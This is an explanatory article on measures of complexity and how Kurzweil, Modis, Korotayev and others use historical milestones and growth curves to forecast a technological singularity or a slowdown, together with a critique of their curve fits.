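# Complexity-based arguments about intelligence and the pace of technological progress

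## What complexity means and how it could support a forecast

Complexity-based arguments about technology use a measurement of how complicated something is to predict how fast technology or intelligence will advance. The thing measured may be a genome, a jet engine, a computer program or the whole record of life and invention. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecast of this kind in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Major turning points in history have come at shorter and shorter intervals, and Kurzweil took this as one sign of an approaching singularity, a date at which technological change becomes unboundedly fast or passes human control. Theodore Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, concludes from the same turning points that complexity has peaked and will now fall. Other writers have used complexity to argue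 that a brain would take less engineering to build than it seems, or that a self-improving program must stall.

Many scientists doubt that measures of complexity mean much. The physicist Rolf Landauer wrote in 1988 that most of them are "conspicuously vacuous", and the lecture slides *Quantitative Complexity Measures* (2010) repeat his verdict. In 1995 the journalist John Horgan mentioned a list of 31 definitions of complexity. Whether a measure of complexity can support a forecast depends partly on which measure is used.

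### Kolmogorov complexity

Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived independently, in the 1960s, at the measure with the cleanest mathematics. Write an object as a string of bits $x$. Its Kolmogorov complexity, or algorithmic complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then halts:

$$K(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $p$ is a program, $\ell(p)$ is its length and $U$ is a general-purpose computer. The definition ignores how long the program runs.

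*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) works through strings much like these three, each a million binary digits long: a run of zeros, the second million binary digits of pi, and the record of a million tosses of a fair coin. A one-line loop prints the zeros, and the only part that depends on the string's length is the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write. Pi looks patternless, but a short program can compute as many of its digits as needed. Printing the pi string therefore takes a small fixed program plus a few dozen bits to mark where to start and stop.

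The coin tosses almost certainly have no such program. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-k}$ programs shorter than $n-k$ bits, so fewer than one string in $2^k$ has a program that saves more than $k$ bits. For example, fewer than one string in a million has a program that saves more than 20 bits. Nearly every record of a million tosses therefore has a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits, and its shortest program essentially contains the whole record and prints it.

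Coin tosses therefore score highest, and Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, treats Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of randomness. Organised objects such as books and genomes contain less information than random strings of the same length, because the need to make sense or to survive constrains them. Bennett adds that some of the information in a genome consists of "frozen accidents", outcomes of evolution that could just as well have been different. A rising $K(x)$ is not by itself a sign of progress, because radio static also has a high $K(x)$.

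Entropy is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity, but $K(x)$ describes a single string, while entropy measures how unpredictable a source is, or how many arrangements a system could be in. A coin that lands heads with probability $p$ has an entropy of $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits per toss, and a long record of $n$ tosses has a Kolmogorov complexity of about $nH(p)$. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the entropy is 0.47 bits per toss, and a million tosses compress to roughly 470,000 bits.

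### Effective complexity and logical depth

The physicist Murray Gell-Mann and his collaborator Seth Lloyd wanted a measure closer to what people mean by "complex" in conversation. They proposed effective complexity, the length of a highly compressed description of an object's regularities, leaving out its random detail. In a 1997 interview, Web of Stories' *Simplicity and complexity. Complex adaptive systems*, Gell-Mann gave the plot of a novel, a culture and a big conglomerate as examples of things whose regularities take a long time to describe.

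Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) define the idea exactly in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*. They treat a theory of the string $x$ as a probability distribution $E$ over strings. A theory's total information is $K(E) + H(E)$, where $K(E)$ is the number of bits needed to state the theory and $H(E)$ is the uncertainty it leaves. They consider only theories under which $x$ would be a typical outcome and whose total information is not much above $K(x)$. The effective complexity of $x$ is the smallest $K(E)$ among these theories.

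For the coin tosses, the theory "a fair coin, tossed a million times" is very short and leaves a million bits of uncertainty. Its length plus that uncertainty roughly equals $K(x)$, so the theory qualifies and the effective complexity is tiny. For the zeros and for pi, the best theory is the short program itself, which leaves no uncertainty. All three strings are therefore simple by this measure, but Ay and colleagues prove that some strings have an effective complexity close to their full length.

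The difficulty is deciding what counts as a regularity. According to *Effective Complexity as a Measure of Information Content* (2022), a string has no unique effective complexity, and for real data the value depends on the investigators' practical and intellectual interests. The formal definition does leave room for judgment, since someone has to choose how typical the string must be and how much extra description length to allow.

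Bennett's preferred measure, logical depth, is the time a near-shortest program takes to produce the object. The essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) makes this precise by calling an object $d$-deep with $s$ bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than $d$ steps is compressible by at least $s$ bits. Any program that produces a deep object quickly is therefore longer than it needs to be. The zeros are shallow because a short loop prints them fast. The coin tosses are also shallow, because a program that contains the whole sequence prints it fast and nothing much shorter exists. The pi string may be deep, since the known short programs for it are slow, but nobody has proved that a short, fast one is impossible.

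| A million binary digits of | Kolmogorov complexity | Effective complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| zeros | very low | very low | low |
| pi (the second million) | very low | very low | possibly high |
| coin tosses | about a million bits | very low | low |

Under what Bennett calls a slow growth law, a fast process can turn a shallow object into a deep one only with low probability. This is the closest any of these measures comes to a statement about time, but the time is counted in computing steps, not years. On Bennett's account, an old rock is shallow if a computer could quickly simulate its uneventful ageing.

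### Structural and computational complexity

Engineers usually start by counting parts. Structural complexity is the number of a system's parts and the pattern of dependence among them, and Sinha and de Weck (2013), in *Structural Complexity Quantification for Engineered Complex Systems*, compute it as

$$C = C_1 + C_2 C_3$$

where $C_1$ adds up the complexity of the individual components, $C_2$ adds up the complexity of the connections between pairs of them, and $C_3$ measures how intricately the connections fit together. They compared an older turbofan jet engine with a newer geared one. The number of components rose from 69 to 73, a mere 6%. Components and connections together rose by 28%, and the full score rose from 548 to 767, or 40%. The score rests partly on judgement: engineers graded the components on a scale from 0 to 5, and for lack of data Sinha and de Weck treated all the connections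 as equally complex. A narrower quantity, design complexity, appears in models of technology. It summarises in one number how many components must change together when an engineer alters one.

The computational complexity of a problem is how the time or memory needed to solve it grows with the problem's size, not how intricate any object is. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the standard contrast between multiplication and factoring. Schoolbook multiplication of two $n$-digit numbers takes about $n^2$ steps, while the fastest known method for factoring an $n$-digit number into primes takes about $2^{n^{1/3}}$ steps. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$.

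A program that factors numbers by trying every possible divisor takes only a few lines of code, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low, but on a thousand-digit number it could run for longer than the universe has existed. Aaronson accordingly distinguishes computational complexity from Kolmogorov complexity, and also from the "other" complexity theory, the study of complex systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* report no current consensus on whether that field's notion of complexity is related to those of computer science. Measuring one of these quantities is therefore not enough to support a conclusion about another.

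### Two limits on measuring Kolmogorov complexity

A shortest program has to be in some programming language, and the choice of language affects its length. The effect has a ceiling. Suppose the shortest Java program for a string is 5,000 bits long. A programmer working in LISP can write a Java compiler in LISP, attach the Java program, and print the same string. The LISP complexity therefore exceeds the Java complexity by at most the length of the compiler, whatever the string. The same holds in the other direction, so for any two general-purpose languages

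$$|K_1(x) - K_2(x)| \le C$$

with a constant $C$ that depends on the languages and not on $x$. Theorists call this the invariance theorem.

Kolmogorov expected the constant for reasonable languages to be "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", in a passage that *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes. The complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would then be practically the same in any of these languages. But in general the constant can be arbitrarily large, as *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) stresses. Someone could design a language in which a one-bit command produces the whole of *War and Peace*. The theory works best for strings that grow without end, because any constant eventually becomes negligible. Grünwald and Vitányi consider a bare statement that one particular object has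 a complexity of so many bits "not very meaningful".

The other, more serious limit is that no program can compute $K(x)$ for every $x$. Suppose one could. Then a search program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose Kolmogorov complexity is at least a given number $m$. The search program consists of a fixed part, $c$ bits long, and the number $m$, which takes at most about $2\log_2 m$ bits to write in a form the computer can read. The string it prints therefore has a complexity of at most about $2\log_2 m + c$. But that string's complexity must also be at least $m$, which is impossible when $m$ is large. For example, if $c$ is 10,000 and $m$ is a million, a program of about 10,040 bits would print a string that no program under a million bits can print.

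$K(x)$ can be approached from above, though. One can run all programs in parallel and keep track of the shortest one that has printed $x$ so far. That program's length can only fall, and it eventually reaches $K(x)$, but in general nobody can tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print $x$. In practice, a file compressor such as gzip gives an upper bound, which is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it. This bound can be very loose. Gzip would leave the pi string at about its original size, even though a far shorter program prints it.

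A measured value of Kolmogorov complexity is therefore always an upper bound. It can help show that a task is no bigger than a certain size, but it is almost no help in showing that the task must be at least that big.

### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Forecasts from complexity mostly rely on one of three curves. Exponential growth proceeds at a constant percentage rate $r$, so the quantity doubles at regular intervals:

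$$x(t) = x_0 e^{rt}$$

Logistic growth starts in the same way, slows, and levels off in an S-curve at a ceiling $L$, with its midpoint at time $t_m$:

$$x(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_m)}}$$

Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date $t_s$, because each doubling takes less time than the one before:

$$x(t) = \frac{A}{t_s - t}$$

The date $t_s$ is a mathematical singularity, a point where a function becomes infinite. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) describes an argument that leads to such a date and traces it to Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. Their speed doubles after two years, so the next two years' worth of research takes them one calendar year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on. Including the first two years, the intervals add up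 to four years. If the speed-up feeds back continuously rather than at each doubling, the speed relative to the start is $2.9/(2.9 - t)$, with $t$ in years, which becomes infinite after 2.9 years. Hutter thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent a literal infinity, so the date is better understood as the point by which the formula must have stopped applying.

A logistic curve is nearly the same as an exponential until it approaches its midpoint, so early data can't be used to tell them apart. Modis fitted both curves to the same historical turning points, and they fitted about equally well except at the most recent one. The next turning point would come in 2033 under the logistic curve and in 2009 under the exponential.

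### From a measure to a forecast

A measure of complexity can support a forecast in four ways, each of which requires an additional premise.

Extrapolating a trend means fitting a curve to past values and extending it to predict future ones. The forecaster has to assume that the curve will keep its shape, that the plotted quantity is related to capability, and that the trend does not result from how the data points were selected. Hutter, who is broadly sympathetic to singularity arguments, repeats a warning from the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber about data selection in Kurzweil's plots. Curves also change shape. Hutter quotes the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. A curve fitted only to the farming centuries would have underestimated the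 modern growth rate by a factor of sixty.

Other arguments bound the size of the task. Some writers take the size of the human genome as a ceiling on the information needed to specify a brain. To forecast a date, they also need a premise linking bits to years, because a short program can take very long to find. Bennett calls an object "cryptic" if working back from the object to a near-shortest program for it is computationally hard. Even once the short description is known, most of the work may remain, and the description's length doesn't show how long that work will take. In the 1997 interview Gell-Mann pointed out that two simple physical theories were believed to fix all the energy levels of atomic nuclei, but that the computation was so long that nobody had yet done it.

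A technology's structure may also predict how fast it improves. If engineers have to redesign many parts to change one, improvements should come slowly. Design complexity might then predict the slope of the technology's experience curve, the observed tendency of unit cost to fall as a power of cumulative production. Because this curve relates cost to production rather than time, predicting a date requires a separate forecast of how much people will make. The link between structure and effort also needs its own evidence. Sinha and de Weck posit that development cost rises non-linearly with structural complexity, and support this with figures from the literature and preliminary experiments in which people assembled simple molecular structures.

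One can also try to prove a limit, for example that a program cut off from outside information cannot go on improving itself forever. Such a proof supports a forecast only if the real system meets the theorem's conditions and the limit is close enough to matter. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents a proof, in the tradition of the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable method of prediction can learn every computable pattern. For any such method, there is a computable sequence of zeros and ones in which the method gives each next digit a probability of at most one half, so it never learns the sequence. The proof is sound, but it covers every computable predictor, however good, so it cannot show that machines will stop improving at a particular level or by a particular year.

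Some limits also rest on conjecture. For a quarter of a century, researchers derived the hardness of many problems from the exponential time hypothesis, which assumes that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, recounts that OpenAI released a proof in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false. The refutation did not make 3-SAT any easier to solve in practice. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, more than any computer could hold.

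## Turning points in history as a measure of complexity

Kurzweil's argument in *The Singularity Is Near* starts from what he named the law of accelerating returns. An evolutionary process, biological or technological, uses the products of one stage to build the next. DNA let living things keep a record of what had worked, brains let animals learn within a lifetime, and people use tools to make better tools. Progress should therefore speed up, and Kurzweil holds that it does so exponentially. He accepts that any one technology reaches limits and follows an S-curve, but argues that a new technology then takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, and the overall trend continues.

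Kurzweil argues that evolution always increases order, which he defines as information that fits a purpose. Radio static has a high Kolmogorov complexity but no order, because it serves no purpose. Evolution usually increases complexity too, but not always. For example, a theory that replaces many special rules with one equation adds order while reducing complexity. Order in this sense is closer to Gell-Mann's effective complexity than to Kolmogorov's measure, but Kurzweil offers no way to compute it for a species or a civilisation. Elsewhere in the book he uses the size of the genome to estimate the brain's complexity. For the history of life and technology, he relies on dates, plotting how long ago each major turning point happened against the time until the next one. With both axes on logarithmic scales, the points fall near a straight line. From this pattern and the growth of computing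 power, he forecasts a singularity in 2045.

One of these graphs uses milestones that Modis had collected for his own work. Modis thinks they point to a slowdown.

### From dates to complexity

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, gathered 302 dates from thirteen lists of major events. The sources included the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the Universe into a single year, the American Museum of Natural History, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. Modis wrote the thirteenth list himself. He sorted the dates into time buckets that grow longer towards the past, chosen so that each would contain one cluster. He used the peaks of the clusters as 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet.

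He then defined the importance of a milestone as

$$\text{importance} = \text{complexity added} \times \text{time to the next milestone}$$

The thought is that an event matters more if it changes more, or if the world then stays as it is for longer. Because the lists contain only the most important events, Modis assumes that all the milestones have the same importance $I$. If $\Delta T_i$ is the time between milestone $i$ and the next one, the complexity that milestone $i$ adds is

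$$\Delta C_i = \frac{I}{\Delta T_i}$$

With $I$ set to 1, a milestone's complexity is one divided by the gap after it. A milestone followed by a 50-year gap gets twice the complexity of one followed by a 100-year gap, whatever the two events were. The calculation doesn't involve counting parts, compressing a description or timing a program, so this quantity has little in common with the measures in the previous section except the name.

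The last step is to fit a curve. On an ordinary time axis the data would lie flat for billions of years and then shoot up, so Modis plots each jump against the milestone's number in the sequence. He fits the slope of a logistic curve, which has the shape of a bell:

$$\Delta C = \frac{M\alpha\,e^{-u}}{(1+e^{-u})^2}, \qquad u = \alpha(x - x_0)$$

Here $x$ is the milestone number, $M$ is the total complexity that will ever accumulate, $\alpha$ sets the steepness, and $x_0$ is the point where the jumps are largest. In 2002 the best fit had $x_0 = 27.89$, just before the Internet at number 28. Modis concluded that complexity had grown fastest around 1990 and that later milestones would come further and further apart.

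Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the exercise for human history alone, with artificial intelligence as the newest milestone. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, listed the same 14 milestones. The last two columns below are calculated from the dates.

| No. | Milestone | Years before 2000 | Gap to next (years) | Jump (1/gap) |
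|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control of fire | 700,000 | 400,000 | 0.0000025 |
| 2 | *Homo sapiens*, spoken language | 300,000 | 200,000 | 0.000005 |
| 3 | Burial of the dead | 100,000 | 60,000 | 0.000017 |
| 4 | Rock art | 40,000 | 29,930 | 0.000033 |
| 5 | Agriculture, first cities | 10,070 | 4,620 | 0.00022 |
| 6 | Wheel, writing | 5,450 | 2,914 | 0.00034 |
| 7 | Buddha, democracy, city states | 2,536 | 1,121 | 0.00089 |
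| 8 | Zero and decimals | 1,415 | 928 | 0.0011 |
| 9 | Renaissance, printing press | 487 | 287 | 0.0035 |
| 10 | Industrial revolution | 200 | 103 | 0.0097 |
| 11 | Modern physics, electricity, cars | 97 | 46 | 0.022 |
| 12 | Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 51 | 46 | 0.022 |
| 13 | Internet, genome sequencing | 5 | 28 | 0.036 |
| 14 | Artificial intelligence | −23 | unknown | unknown |

The Internet (1995) and AI (2023) are 28 years apart, so the Internet's jump is 1/28, or 0.036. AI's jump can't be calculated this way yet because the next milestone hasn't happened. The curve fitted to the first thirteen jumps gives AI a value of 0.0363, which corresponds to a gap of 1/0.0363, or about 27.5 years, so the next milestone should come in about 2050. This fit uses only the 56 dates for events that appear at least twice in the 2025 data. A fit to all 128 dates gives AI 0.0350 and puts the next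 milestone in 2052. The fits put the following milestones in 2085 or 2092, and then in 2142 or 2163.

For the next milestone, the elaborate fit gives almost the same forecast as assuming the last gap will repeat. Only the forecasts for later milestones depend on complexity having peaked.

### Three curves through the same milestones

Modis also fitted an exponential to the 28 milestones. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social change at HSE University in Moscow, tried a third curve. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, took the list in the version Kurzweil had used, without the Big Bang. He divided one by each gap, as Modis had, but called the result the rate of turning points per year and fitted it against the date:

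$$\text{rate} = \frac{2.054}{2029 - t}$$

In 1829, 200 years before the singular date, the formula gives about one turning point per century. In the year 29 it gives about one per thousand years, and two million years ago about one per million years. The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.999, where 1 would be perfect. Korotayev then applied the same method to a list by the physicist Alexander Panov and obtained $1.886/(2027 - t)$, with an equally high $R^2$.

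| Curve | Plotted against | Next turning points after the Internet |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (Modis) | milestone number | 2009, 2015, 2018 |
| Logistic (Modis) | milestone number | 2033, 2078, 2146 |
| Hyperbola (Korotayev) | date | 2012, 2020, 2024 |

The dates in the last row come from applying Korotayev's formula at each successive milestone. The Internet came 34 years before 2029, so the first gap is 34/2.054, or 16.6 years.

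The exponential and the hyperbola are in fact nearly the same curve. If the jumps grow exponentially with milestone number, each gap is a fixed fraction $q$ of the one before. All the gaps still to come, starting with the current gap $\Delta T$, then add up to a finite time:

$$t_s - t = \Delta T(1 + q + q^2 + \dots) = \frac{\Delta T}{1-q}$$

The rate $1/\Delta T$ is therefore $1/(1-q)$ divided by the time left until $t_s$, which is a hyperbola. In Modis's 2002 fit, $q$ is 0.47, so the numerator is 1.89, close to Korotayev's 2.054. Korotayev faults Kurzweil for calling the acceleration exponential when it is hyperbolic. Korotayev is right when the rate is plotted against calendar time, but the same data are exponential when plotted against milestone number.

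The data do little to settle whether the curve is exponential or logistic. In 2002 Modis reported a confidence level of 70% for the logistic and 30% for the exponential, and warned that these figures left out some sources of error. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he called the logistic's better fit and the position of the last data point "weak arguments". He put more weight on the exponential's prediction of a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. That is a good reason to expect the exponential to fail at some point, but it does not show that complexity peaked in the 1990s, because the curve could keep accelerating for another century before levelling off.

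Modis's attempt to confirm his result independently shows how loosely the data determine the date of the peak. A reviewer pointed him to a list of 13 critical transitions in Richard Coren's *The Evolutionary Trajectory*. A logistic curve fitted the list well, but its midpoint fell around 1860. Modis called this exceptionally good agreement with his own date of 1990, given how few points Coren had, but conceded that the agreement must be fortuitous. The 130-year difference is small on a scale of billions of years, but it is about three times as long as the wait for the next milestone, which he was trying to forecast.

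### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

Korotayev does not expect a singularity in 2029, and his main reason is what happened to an earlier hyperbola. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published an article in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had found that world population from the year 1 to 1958 closely followed a hyperbola that becomes infinite on that day. Korotayev uses a rounded version,

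$$N = \frac{215{,}000}{2027 - t}$$

where $N$ is in millions. It matches population estimates from 1000 to 1970 with an $R^2$ of 0.996. For 1970 it gives 3.8 billion people, and the actual figure was about 3.7 billion.

Growth began to fall below the curve in the early 1970s. The formula gave 8 billion people for 2000, when the actual population was about 6.1 billion, and 31 billion for 2020, when it was fewer than 8 billion. The doomsday date passed three weeks ago with about 8.3 billion people alive. According to Korotayev, von Foerster's group meant that a centuries-old pattern was about to end, not that the population would become infinite. The pattern broke within about fifteen years of the article, half a century before the doomsday date.

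Korotayev reads 2029 the same way. He argues that the pace of turning points has already stopped accelerating and begun to slow, and cites research finding that long-term growth in the economy and in science and technology has slowed since about 1973. His hyperbola contains no slowdown, so this part of the forecast depends entirely on the comparison with population and the economic evidence.

Korotayev argues that population and the rate of turning points should be related because more people means more potential inventors, and more inventions allow more people to live. He reports calculations by Alexey Fomin in which population grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 2.8 from one turning point to the next, while the time between turning points shrank by about the same factor. If that holds, the rate of turning points is proportional to the number of people.

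But if the rate of turning points is proportional to population, it would level off when population does, and fall only if population falls. Panov's list has a gap of 41 years after 1950, when about 2.5 billion people were alive. With 8.3 billion people, the same proportion gives a turning point about every 12 years, which would be the fastest pace in history even though it had stopped accelerating. Modis gets a decline by linking complexity to population growth instead. In his fit, the yearly increase in population peaked in 1997, about 25 years before complexity did, and he suggests that newborns need about that long before they can contribute much. He grants that this does not prove a causal link. Both versions assume that people will keep doing the inventing, an assumption Solomonoff drops in his argument about AI systems that take over research.

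An acceleration followed by a slowdown is easy to write down. LePoire, in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, combines the two in one equation for a quantity $y$ that runs from 0 to 1:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\,[y(1-y)]^2$$

While $y$ is small, $1-y$ is nearly 1 and the equation reduces to $dy/dt = ky^2$, whose solution is a hyperbola. Growth is fastest at $y = 1/2$ and then slows. Early data are not enough to distinguish this curve from the hyperbola, which has no ceiling, just as they are not enough to distinguish a logistic curve from an exponential.

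### Why the fit is so good

An $R^2$ of 0.999 would normally be impressive. Here most of it comes from the way the rate is defined. Suppose someone picks one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The event 1,000 years ago has a gap of 900 years after it, and the event 100 years ago has a gap of 90. In general, an event $T$ years ago has a gap of $0.9T$, so its rate is

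$$\frac{1}{0.9T} = \frac{1.11}{T}$$

This is an exact hyperbola, with its singularity on the day the list was made. The events could be anything, including the births of obscure people. The same method, used in 1900, would have put the singularity in 1900.

Any other even spacing on a logarithmic scale also gives a hyperbola. If each event is $r$ times as long ago as the next one, the hyperbola's numerator is $1/(1 - 1/r)$. Korotayev's 2.054 corresponds to an $r$ of about 2, so each milestone in the list he analysed is roughly twice as far from 2029 as the one after it. LePoire's table of transitions is almost evenly spaced on this scale, starting at 15 billion, 5 billion, 1.5 billion, 500 million and 150 million years ago and continuing to shrink by factors of about three down to 150 and 50 years ago.

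Real lists are less regular, but uneven spacing barely shows on these graphs. If the ratio between neighbouring milestones ranges from 1.5 to 4, the number on top ranges from 3 down to 1.33, a factor of a little over two. Korotayev's graph covers more than eight powers of ten, so points scattered by a factor of two still lie very close to the line. Even large changes to the dates make little difference. In Modis's older list, *Homo sapiens* appeared 555,000 years ago and people tamed fire 325,000 years ago. His new list puts fire first, 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* 300,000 years ago. Modis got a bell-shaped curve of about the same width from both lists.

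Korotayev (2024) has conceded the point for another series. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* applies the method to the early Universe, from the first instants after the Big Bang to the formation of later generations of stars. The rate of transitions fell as 0.549 divided by the time since the Big Bang, with an $R^2$ of 0.999996, but Korotayev remarks that the correlation "seems too good". The events are so far apart on a logarithmic scale that the gap before each one nearly equals the time from the Big Bang to that event, so the definition of the rate produces the curve "independent of the data". He suggests instead numbering the events and checking whether their times form a geometric sequence, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.97 for ten cosmic events.

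He does not extend the concession to the two lists for life on Earth. The effect is weaker there, because neighbouring events differ in age by a factor of two or three rather than millions. But the calculation above shows that it is still strong enough to account for most of the fit. The $R^2$ shows only that Modis and Panov spread their milestones fairly evenly over a logarithmic scale. They may have done so because history accelerated, or because people remember the recent past in more detail.

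Population data do not have this weakness, because demographers can estimate how many people were alive at a given date without judging which of them were important. Von Foerster's population curve is therefore much better evidence that something in human history accelerated hyperbolically, although population later stopped following the curve.

### Who chooses the milestones

Modis raised the problem of memory himself in 2012. An acquaintance had told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone in a thousand years would know what Facebook or the Internet had been. Fewer events stand out the further back one looks, and Modis wrote that this alone could explain the exponential pattern. Hutter raises the same worry about selection, which he takes from Schmidhuber.

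Modis answered in 2025 that events of the very highest importance survive the passage of time, and that his forecast depends mostly on the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance on. People are unlikely to have forgotten anything that important in so short a period. His point about forgetting is plausible, but recent events can also look more important than they will later. In a list that ends in the present, that error is most likely among the latest milestones, which matter most to the forecast.

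The recent milestones also have the least support. Of the twelve outside lists from 2002, only Sagan's reached into the twentieth century, and one second of his calendar stands for nearly 500 years. The dates for the last hundred years therefore came almost entirely from Modis. He later listed other weaknesses. Boyer's list had arrived without dates, so Modis supplied them, and one source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. The 2025 data draw on Sagan, Boyer, a list Modis wrote with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and 25 milestones from ChatGPT that Modis checked and edited. He had emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates, and four scientists, two of them laureates, each suggested one or two additions.

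Korotayev had his own doubts about the lists, including the choice of events and their dates, but he changed his mind because Modis and Panov had worked independently. Modis compiled his list in Geneva and Panov his in Moscow at almost the same time, and neither knew of the other. They had no sources in common. Modis used Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were Russian works and nine more were Russian translations. The two lists have little in common between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, yet they give almost the same formula, with singular dates only two years apart.

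This rules out copying, but two people can have the same habit independently. Anyone who covers everything from the origin of life to the present in twenty or thirty steps has to leave large gaps in the distant past, and the result is a hyperbola whichever events they choose. The two lists name different events, which therefore counts against the idea that the formula describes those events.

The close agreement on the date is also partly luck. Panov's last rate comes from the gap between the information revolution (1950) and the collapse of the Communist bloc (1991). Multiplying these 41 years by 1.886 gives 77 years, which leads from 1950 to 2027. If Panov had chosen a closing event from 2001 and the rest of the curve had stayed the same, the date would have moved to about 2046. The fitting method matters just as much, since Panov's own calculation from the same list put the singularity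 in 2004. Korotayev also mentions the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 calculated 1921 by one method and 2025 by another.

### Did AI arrive on schedule?

Modis's 2002 fit gave the Internet a complexity jump of 0.0265, which implied a gap of 38 years between 1995 and the next milestone in 2033. An exponential fit gave a jump of 0.0744 and a gap of 13.4 years. In his article on entropy and the singularity, Modis observed that the exponential fit predicted five new milestones by 2021 and that none had appeared. He suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, together with a human mission to Mars.

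Modis now dates AI to 2023 and acknowledges that it came ten years earlier than the logistic curve predicted. The actual jump of 0.036 is about 35% above the logistic forecast and about half the exponential one, so the logistic did better on his own choice of milestones. But supporters of the exponential could reply that smartphones and deep learning arrived in the years when Modis counted no milestones, and there is no agreed test for what counts. The fourteenth milestone in the 2026 article is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", so social media is now part of a milestone, but one dated about two decades after Facebook's launch. If Modis had counted the smartphone as a separate milestone in 2007, the Internet's gap would have been 12 years and its jump 0.083, a little above the exponential forecast.

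AI's early arrival also matters for the claim that complexity has peaked. In the table of 14 milestones, no gap is longer than the one before it, and the last three are 46, 46 and 28 years. The measured jumps in complexity have therefore never fallen, and the fitted curve declines only beyond the data. The new fit, which includes AI's early arrival, moved the peak from just before the Internet to milestone 13.71, about seven tenths of the way from the Internet to AI, or around 2015. Modis concluded both in 2002 and two decades later that the world was at its peak of change, but he placed that peak at a later date the second time.

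No one can tell whether the jumps are really falling until a fifteenth milestone can be dated. A gap of much more than 28 years would be the first measured decline in the series, while a shorter gap would move the peak again. In 2026 Modis described the method as a "heuristic indicator" and left open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or decline.

### Entropy and the coffee cup

Modis has a second argument for a decline, which does not depend on the last few dates. He defines entropy $S$ as a system's information content and complexity $C$ as its capacity to take in information at a given time. Entropy is then the complexity accumulated so far, and complexity is the rate at which entropy grows:

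$$C = \frac{dS}{dt}$$

In a closed system, one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings, entropy rises until it reaches a maximum. Modis takes this rise to follow an S-curve and treats complexity as the curve's slope. The slope of an S-curve is bell-shaped, so complexity must first rise and then fall.

The second law of thermodynamics implies that the entropy of a closed system does not decrease, but it does not fix the shape of the rise or the date of its steepest point. Modis's equation fails in simple cases. At equilibrium, entropy has stopped growing, so the equation gives zero complexity. For this reason, Modis concedes in both 2025 and 2026 that the relation cannot be "rigorously generalized", but he keeps it as a qualitative guide.

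His favourite illustration is a cup of coffee with cream, which the physicist Sean Carroll made popular. At first the cream sits on top of the coffee, and the cup is easy to describe. It is easy to describe again once the two have mixed completely. In between, the swirls and tendrils would take a long description. Scott Aaronson, Carroll and Lauren Ouellette tried to measure this rise and fall in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014).

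Aaronson and colleagues simulated the cup as a square grid of cells, starting with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step the program picks two neighbouring cells with different contents and swaps them. To estimate entropy, they compressed an image of the whole grid with gzip and measured the file size. That size keeps growing as the liquids mix, because a random pattern of cells hardly compresses. To estimate complexity, they blurred the image before compressing it, by averaging the cells over small blocks and rounding each average to one of a few shades. Blurring removes the random detail and leaves the large-scale pattern, much as effective complexity is meant to do.

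The compressed size of the blurred image rose and then fell. The image showed two plain areas at the start and a single even shade at the end. The peak size grew roughly in proportion to the width of the grid, while the final entropy grew with the grid's area. So in a grid with a hundred cells on each side, the pattern accounts for on the order of a hundred units of information, compared with ten thousand for the whole grid.

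In a second version, the cream particles wandered independently and could share a cell. Aaronson and colleagues proved that the complexity then never becomes large, although the entropy still rises to its maximum. Their first measurements had shown a hump for this version too, but only because rounding made blocks near the boundary between two shades flip back and forth at random. Correcting for this removed the hump, while the one in the first version remained. Rising entropy is therefore not enough to produce a peak in complexity, which also depends on how the parts interact and how the observer blurs the picture.

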